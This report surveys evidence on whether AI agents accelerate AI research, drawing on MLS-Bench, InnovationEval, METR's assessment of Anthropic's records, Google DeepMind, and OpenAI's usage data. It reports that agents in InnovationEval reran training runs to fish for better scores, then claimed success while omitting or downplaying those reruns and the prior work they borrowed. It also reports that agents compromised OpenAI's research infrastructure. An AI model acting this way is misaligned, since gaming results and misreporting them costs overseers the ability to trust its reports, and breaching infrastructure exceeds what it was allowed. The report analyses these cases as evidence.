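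*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem directly. In each of 140 tasks, an agent had to improve one part of a machine learning system with a method that worked in at least three settings. The agents, which used models from early 2026, were better at tuning than at inventing methods, and they were far from reliably beating the best human methods. Giving them more computing power, attempts or background information was not enough to fix this.

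None of the tests of small models included trying an agent's new training method on a leading model. Google did use AlphaEvolve's gain in training Gemini, but that gain was a faster way to do the same arithmetic, so nobody had to guess whether a larger model would learn differently.

### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, InnovationEval, which Epoch AI ran to see whether agents could carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) and asked it to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The agent had to think of the idea, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop, all without internet access.

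Epoch compared the results with a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main agents, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper, so their scores measure how much of the human researchers' advance they could match on their own.

Sol did best. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

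Both agents nevertheless reported that they had succeeded. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Their records show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned these runs only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own.

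Such repetition can easily hide the size of a real improvement. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. A method that really improves scores by half a point would look worse if its developers reported a typical run.

The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had based them on. Owen and Bye point out that the reports, though not directly untrue, left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

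Epoch also tested agents that had information about SDPO, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was preparing its results, and both seemed to have memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report did not mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Fable 5 did not match the paper's result even though Epoch gave it the text.

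### Two unpublished papers

Even InnovationEval gives agents a score to improve, but much research has no such score because the researcher first has to decide what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI use and a separate budget for chips. The human researchers who had worked on the same questions then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

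The agents' two papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the researchers had tried first.

The agents struggled to decide what their experiments meant. They ruled out hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, then spent days on less promising ones. Kirgis and colleagues report that one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The AI reviewers available to them found many of the faults that the human researchers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

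The review was not neutral, because the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But their objections were detailed enough that bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. For example, one agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

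### Ideas, execution and checking

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that research agents can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. The bottleneck is choosing which ones to run. In their tests, language models that predicted which experiments would work raised the best gain by 15.8% when they had research knowledge from the same setting, and by 11.6% when the knowledge came from other settings. These predictions are useful but don't come close to removing the need for experiments.

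How good a research idea looks is a poor guide to how well it will work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a large study in which reviewers judged AI-generated research ideas more novel than those of human experts. The AI's advantage disappeared once people had carried out the ideas.

Execution is partly solved, since agents can write code and keep experiments running, but they struggled to reproduce SDPO even when they knew the method. Prime Intellect found that weaker agents often took a crash as evidence against the idea they were testing. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of errors in its own code. Almost all the agents came up with the same successful ideas. The best ones did better because they repeated uncertain tests and revisited rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

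In these tests, interpreting results limits agents more than writing code or proposing ideas does. An agent that misreads its results will also choose the wrong thing to try next.

When agents' reports are unreliable, some of the work moves back to people, who have to check them. Suppose that agents complete 100 projects and claim success in all of them, but only five succeeded. If a researcher needs two days to check each claim, checking takes 200 days, or 40 days for each real result. Researchers who could find such a result themselves in 30 days would be better off without the agents. If the agents instead admitted failure in 80 of the projects, people would have only 20 claims to check, and checking would take eight days per result, a fifth as long, even though the agents were no better at research.

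Automatic checks can also reduce this burden. Prime Intellect accepted a new record only after eight training runs with random starting values that the agent couldn't change, and set a standard that an inadequate method would pass by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. An AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. But a test like this confirms only the score, so someone still has to find out whether the method is new and whether it will work on a larger model.

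### One method and two agents

InnovationEval has so far covered one research problem, with two agents that had not seen the answer. SDPO may have been unusually hard to match, or the agents may have been unlucky. Epoch also compared the agents with a successful paper rather than with a group of researchers who had the same budget and might have failed. Most attempts to invent a better training method probably fail, so an agent could fall well short of SDPO and still be as good as a typical researcher.

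Agents are also improving quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. In Prime Intellect's test, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, both released in 2026, was larger than the remaining gap between Fable 5 and the human record. Tests of open-ended research don't yet have enough results to show whether agents are improving as fast at that kind of work. An agent that gets much better at raising a score may also get better at interpreting experiments, but it could just as well get better at exploiting the score.

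It is also unclear how much invention AI companies need. In METR's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas made it only about 1.5 times faster again. Agents that never had a deep idea could therefore contribute a great deal to a similar project. But many of the largest gains came from methods that researchers elsewhere had already invented. Agents could run out of such methods much faster than people did, and further progress would then depend on inventing new ones.

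## Anthropic's research records and the outside assessment of them

An AI agent that cannot do good research alone may still make human researchers much faster. Finding out whether this speeds up progress requires evidence from inside an AI company, where people and agents work on the same models and share the same chips. Anthropic has published some of its records and let METR examine many others. These records are the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress, though outsiders can check only part of that evidence.

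### Code and work done by Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

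Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes made Anthropic's software more reliable but didn't save four years of planned work.

By August, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. The company released this figure in September with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude also collaborated on about 90% of the work, doing large parts of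 it under close direction. The 90% presumably includes the work Claude led, since the two shares add up to more than 100%.

These figures measure activity rather than progress. If a company's researchers complete 74 tasks a month and Claude takes on 26 more that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude leads 26% of the company's work, but the company's models may improve no faster than before. The rise from zero to 26% in six months does show that agents quickly became able to do much more of the work.

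Other tests have found that AI agents do best when a computer can score the result, and Anthropic's tests of research skill fit this pattern. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Claude's judgement has improved less. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a wrong choice, and asked several models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model five months older. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

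Anthropic has also run into new bottlenecks. As its engineers merged more code, human review began to hold them up, and staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this automated review on older code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

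### From code to research labour

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if they produce 8 times as much code. The answer is a labour uplift, meaning how many times faster they would have to do everything without AI to match what they do with it. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES function with an elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) of 1, the uplift $U$ is

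$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding used to take.

Kwa finds that the choice of $\sigma$ hardly matters here if researchers divide their time to produce the most research, although it would normally matter a great deal.

| $\sigma$ between code and other work | Coding speed with AI | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
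|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with faster tools will spend less time coding. Only an enormous gain in coding speed could then produce 8 times as much code, and that gain frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers will code for most of the day, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, but only because the increase happens to be about eightfold. For $\sigma$ close to 1, the effect of $\sigma$ on the uplift is proportional to

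$$\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M$$

which is zero when $M$ equals $e^2$, or about 7.4. Kwa sums this up as "Because 8 ≈ e²".

The same reasoning is evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's job. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would at most double their code, however fast the tools became, because the other half of their work would still take time. They have produced 8 times as much code.

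This assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time, which is doubtful because directing agents can be fun and some people may build tools that nobody needs. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor, the true increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

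Research also needs compute, so a labour uplift of 2.5 doesn't make research 2.5 times faster. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the research speedup is the labour uplift raised to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. By this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times faster, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

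### The August risk report

Cotra explains that a doubling in the rate of progress would reach a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, if AI is plausibly the cause. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much.

The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a significant gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup by a factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

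METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's tests were becoming less helpful for deciding this. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

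### METR's assessment

METR published a much fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

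The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

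Based on all the evidence, including what METR could not publish, most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and 80% of that was due to AI, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would multiply that pace by about 1.7.

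Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. In this account, coding had limited the number of experiments, and AI removed much of that limit. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated how much more research labour would be needed to double progress. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so the growth rates of the two add up. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for the whole acceleration. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from software, and $x$ how many times faster software must now improve. For overall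 progress to double,

$$s\,x + (1-s) = 2 \quad\text{so}\quad x = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

Software must now improve 3 times as fast if it contributed half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it contributed two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better software in turn requires both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

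This is only enough to start the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift may need to be about 10, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day.

Both sides of the argument about bottlenecks can cite this result. A ninefold increase in labour triples the pace of software progress and doubles the pace of overall progress, so progress speeds up much less than labour grows. But doubling the pace of overall progress is still a very large effect for a company that was already improving its models quickly.

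The calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling, so it can't show whether more labour would keep helping. The table compares this function with a CES function in which $\rho$ is −0.4, the value sceptics borrowed from manufacturing. Both columns assume that software contributed half of earlier progress, that labour and compute have equal weights, and that ideas have not yet become harder to find.

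| Labour uplift | Overall pace, no ceiling | Overall pace, $\rho$ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 5.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 3.3 times |

An uplift of 12 roughly doubles the pace of progress in both cases, and METR's data are far too imprecise to separate 1.8 from 2.2. But with no ceiling, progress would keep accelerating as AI added more labour, whereas with $\rho$ at −0.4 it could never exceed 3.3 times its old pace, and about a third of the possible speedup would already have happened.

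METR's result is harder to reconcile with a very tight bottleneck. If $\rho$ were −1, even unlimited labour could only double software progress, and overall progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast. Davidson similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists expected. This argument holds if METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause. But METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times, which even a tight bottleneck allows.

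### Estimates from Anthropic's staff

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the calculated uplift of 10.

The agreement may be a coincidence. People answered the polls by clicking emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had concluded that even a more formal survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are bad at answering such questions. Some outsiders had already doubted the fourfold gain that staff reported in March. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone at the company work four times faster at everything.

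Kwa's estimate of the uplift is much lower, at 2.5. In Cotra's calculation, that would make software progress about 1.6 times faster and overall progress about 1.3 times faster. Kwa used data from the spring, and Anthropic has built better models since, which explains part of the difference. Kwa also left out any help that AI gives with planning experiments or interpreting results. But these two things are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2.5 and 10. More likely, the uplift is lower than Cotra's figure, progress has less than doubled, or extra labour helps more than Cotra assumed.

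### Bottlenecks ahead

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding on whether the bottleneck is moving. But outsiders can't evaluate it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

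METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, then, the acceleration comes mostly from AI helping people, whose judgement could become the next limit.

Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better models must supply more research labour, more labour must produce more research, and more research must produce better models. Davidson became much more confident that better models supply more labour. The assessment is less informative about whether more labour will keep producing more research, because a shortage of compute could still appear later. Anthropic's training compute also grew throughout the period,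 so the results don't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

### Objections to the index

Benchmark scores rise when models get better at tasks with clear answers, and METR says it is unsure how far these gains carry over to other work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index (AECI) contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's original, whose scores for the strongest models depend more on mathematics. If so, AECI may exaggerate general progress. Todd still pays more attention to AECI because coding skill matters more for AI that improves AI.

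The apparent acceleration could also be a one-time jump. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belongs to a new and larger family of models, and a single jump in a steady trend can look like a steeper trend. Mowshowitz accepts that someone could make this case from public models alone, but argues that the scores of newer unreleased models contradict it. METR also thinks those scores make a lasting change more plausible.

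A jump and a steeper trend can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that scores rose 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast after it as before. On this reading, much of the doubling comes from one unusually large step, but the acceleration is still substantial. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make any later increase look larger.

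More data may not settle the matter, because the benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated. METR's own tests of public models have the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Redactions and commercial interest

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

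Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, since METR relied on the hidden evidence for its conclusions. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can reasonably give METR's judgement some weight, but they can't treat it like a published measurement.

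METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, and it was free to disclose where redactions mattered. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

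*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. Investors might well pay more for a company whose products help to improve themselves, which is a good reason to be wary of evidence selected by Anthropic.

But Anthropic also had reasons to play down the acceleration. A doubling of research speed would cross a threshold in its safety policy, and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, though privately it thought AI might have.

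## Research records from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also looked for an acceleration in its own research and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The report came out in October 2026, the month Google released Argon, its first Gemini 4 model. It also found that people remain involved in AI research, although AI is automating some components. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process up to a finished model, so individual steps may still have become much faster.

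### Google DeepMind's capability index

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index rose at a steady rate over about two years.

Models soon saturate any single benchmark and start near zero on new ones, so an average of the raw scores would mean little. An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Each model has an ability $C$, each benchmark has a difficulty $D$, and the expected score is

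$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

where $k$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If $k$ is 0.2, a model whose ability matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 points above it scores 88%, and a model 30 points above it scores 99.8%. A benchmark therefore reveals little about models far above its difficulty, and the index needs a supply of harder ones. Google DeepMind's index may differ in its details.

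A straight line on such a scale still means fast progress. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Each doubling of software efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points, so 14 points a year is about three doublings, or roughly a ninefold gain. Google DeepMind's steady line fits this industry-wide trend and covers much the same period. The steady line is evidence against a further speedup from AI, on top of the one that reasoning models brought.

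Argon scored above the trend line, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. This is plausible, because if Argon's training used twice as much compute as the trend implied, that alone would put it about 4.5 points ahead, or nearly four months of progress at Epoch's rate. Scores for single models are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is five points wide. But "organisational investment" is vague and could include buying more compute for coding agents. To rule out AI as a cause, the company would have to show how much each kind of investment contributed.

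### Code changes that still need people

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but Decrypt reports that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Agents made the other 12% or so alone. A change counts toward the 88% even if AI wrote nearly every line, for example when an engineer rejects the agent's first version and corrects a setting in the second.

This share doesn't rule out a large gain in productivity. Suppose a change used to take an engineer two hours, and an agent has cut this to 40 minutes for 88% of changes and to zero for the rest. The average falls to 35 minutes, so engineers get through changes 3.4 times as fast. If they still need 100 minutes for each of the 88%, they get through changes only 1.4 times as fast. The gain depends on how much of people's time each change takes, which the 88% figure doesn't measure.

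Google DeepMind also has records of how agents perform on its own research engineering tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal records from Google and OpenAI to check forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. One common forecasting method converts a model's score on Epoch's index into a task length on METR's benchmark. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, this method gave lengths 41 times those in Google's records and 33 times those in OpenAI's. The *AI 2027* scenario gave lengths 114 and 111 times those in the records, respectively.

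Part of the gap may come from the method, because real work at a company is messier than a benchmark and the conversion is an extrapolation. The gap also concerns how capable agents are, not whether research is getting faster. An agent that can reliably do only short tasks might still save a researcher hours every day. Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could manage grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which bears more directly on whether research is accelerating.

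### Kavukcuoglu's statements in November

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks after the safety report. He said on the company's podcast that agents controlled part of its computing power and used it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model. Schock (2026) summarised these remarks in *Deepmind* on 25 November and added that Kavukcuoglu considered recursive self-improvement still some way off.

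*Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) describes agents that choose experiments and manage their own budgets. Lambert had expected companies to be unwilling to let agents use huge amounts of compute as they liked. Google DeepMind has not disclosed what share of its compute the agents control, so it is unclear whether it is now doing this. One percent would be an experiment in management, but a third would mean that agents already set much of the research agenda.

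Four days later the Financial Times published an interview. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The Financial Times headline made the stronger claim that the recent leap "is from self-improvement". Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) lists that headline among its sources.

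In the interview, self-improvement meant AI helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own, and that he said people would keep overseeing it. He may have called self-improvement distant on the podcast because the term seems to have meant a loop that no longer needs people, and a major factor in the newspaper because there it meant any substantial help from AI.

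### Whether both accounts can be true

The dates explain only part of the difference. Google released Argon on 13 October and had released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by 18 November. The safety report could not have covered all the later work. But models released within five weeks of Argon must have been in development for some time before it, and Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of releases that included Argon. In October Google had credited Argon's unusually high score to compute and organisation.

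A faster release schedule doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. Faisal describes the four models as different trade-offs between speed and depth, so some of them may be versions of similar technology for different uses. Companies can also release models sooner after finishing them. For example, if a company finishes a better model every six months and normally waits four months to release it, waiting only one month with the third model would cut the gap before that release from six months to three, even though research had not sped up.

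The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if they use different baselines. The safety report compares the pace of progress with the past, whereas Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what would have happened without AI. If harder research problems alone would have slowed progress to 0.7 times its old pace, and AI makes research 1.4 times faster, the resulting pace is 0.98 times the old one. The index would then be nearly steady, even though AI was a major factor in every gain. Anthropic had said something similar when it described AI as key to maintaining its pace.

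Both accounts can therefore be true, but on this reading, Kavukcuoglu's claim is much weaker than the headline. The company published no measurement with the interview showing that progress had sped up since October. Until it does, the index is better evidence about the rate of progress, even though it is older and comes from the same company.

### Agent use at OpenAI

In two reports, OpenAI has published more detail about how its researchers use AI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent runtime for every day of human work. Before June, total agent runtime was less than the time people worked.

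Runtime is a poor measure of output, because an agent may spend all night on something a person could have done in an hour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly objects that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI agreed that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such figures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

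The cost per researcher rose quickly too. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The median had jumped in late July, which Willison (2026) guesses was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* that the figure for top researchers had reached $23,000 a day by November. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $23,000 a day to $5.75 million. OpenAI presumably spends less than it charges customers, but the heaviest users take up computing power that it could otherwise sell or use for experiments.

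Fortune (2026) describes a few people as comfortable running many agents at once, and most as using them sparingly. Some of this difference reflects different jobs, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

### Success on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which followed on 18 November, also looks at how well agents do different kinds of work. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At the extremes, Udinmwen reports, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Inference code matters for research as well as for customers, because reinforcement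 learning requires models to generate huge numbers of answers during training.

These differences greatly affect how much time agents save. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
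| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |

In this example, agents greatly speed up work on training checks but barely speed up work on complex inference code. A project that needs both will spend a growing share of its time on the inference code. Actual savings could be larger, since a failed attempt may still contain useful work and a researcher can do something else while the agent runs.

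Success rates are also hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they give better agents harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat or fall while the agents improve. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which are probably the cases where the research itself is most uncertain.

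### More code, but not many more experiments

In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not explain all of the increase. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read OpenAI's charts as showing that by November agent use was roughly ten times its July level and code per contributor had risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

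Grendel1209 sees this as evidence against METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, Grendel1209 argues, so a gain that large should be visible at OpenAI too. The argument has some merit, and a shift in the bottleneck from writing code to compute would produce this pattern. In September, OpenAI had said that compute might become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks eased. But as with Naam's token figures, researchers may be running better experiments instead of more of them.

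A more direct measure is how well OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen. On 24 November METR published an analysis of OpenAI's own data, which showed a jump in progress around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that AI need not have caused the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved an old problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used compute it had been unable to use well before. gw presents this as the default explanation but does not claim it is proven. Even a real jump in capabilities is therefore weak evidence of AI's contribution unless we also know what else the company changed.

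### Steps that remain with people

OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents use only a tiny share of their output on high-level planning. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once in more than half of them. InnovationEval found a similar weakness in judging experiments, though *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cautions that agents may not need to be good at open-ended research for self-improvement to continue.

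Human technical support has become less of a bottleneck at OpenAI. The teams that run its research infrastructure held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions, which freed its members to improve other systems. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. AI agents seem to have removed the wait for help without creating an equal delay elsewhere.

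But agents have also created a new source of delay. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI added further restrictions on Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total fell by only about 2%, but work on the most capable model slowed because OpenAI could not yet run it safely enough. Security can therefore become the bottleneck when less trustworthy agents speed up research.

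### Comparing companies' own records

Only Google DeepMind and OpenAI can count their own experiments and see how their staff use unreleased models, and they are the first to test those models. Their records are good evidence of what work agents do, but weaker evidence of how much agents speed up progress, because no company has published a comparison with similar teams that had to work without AI.

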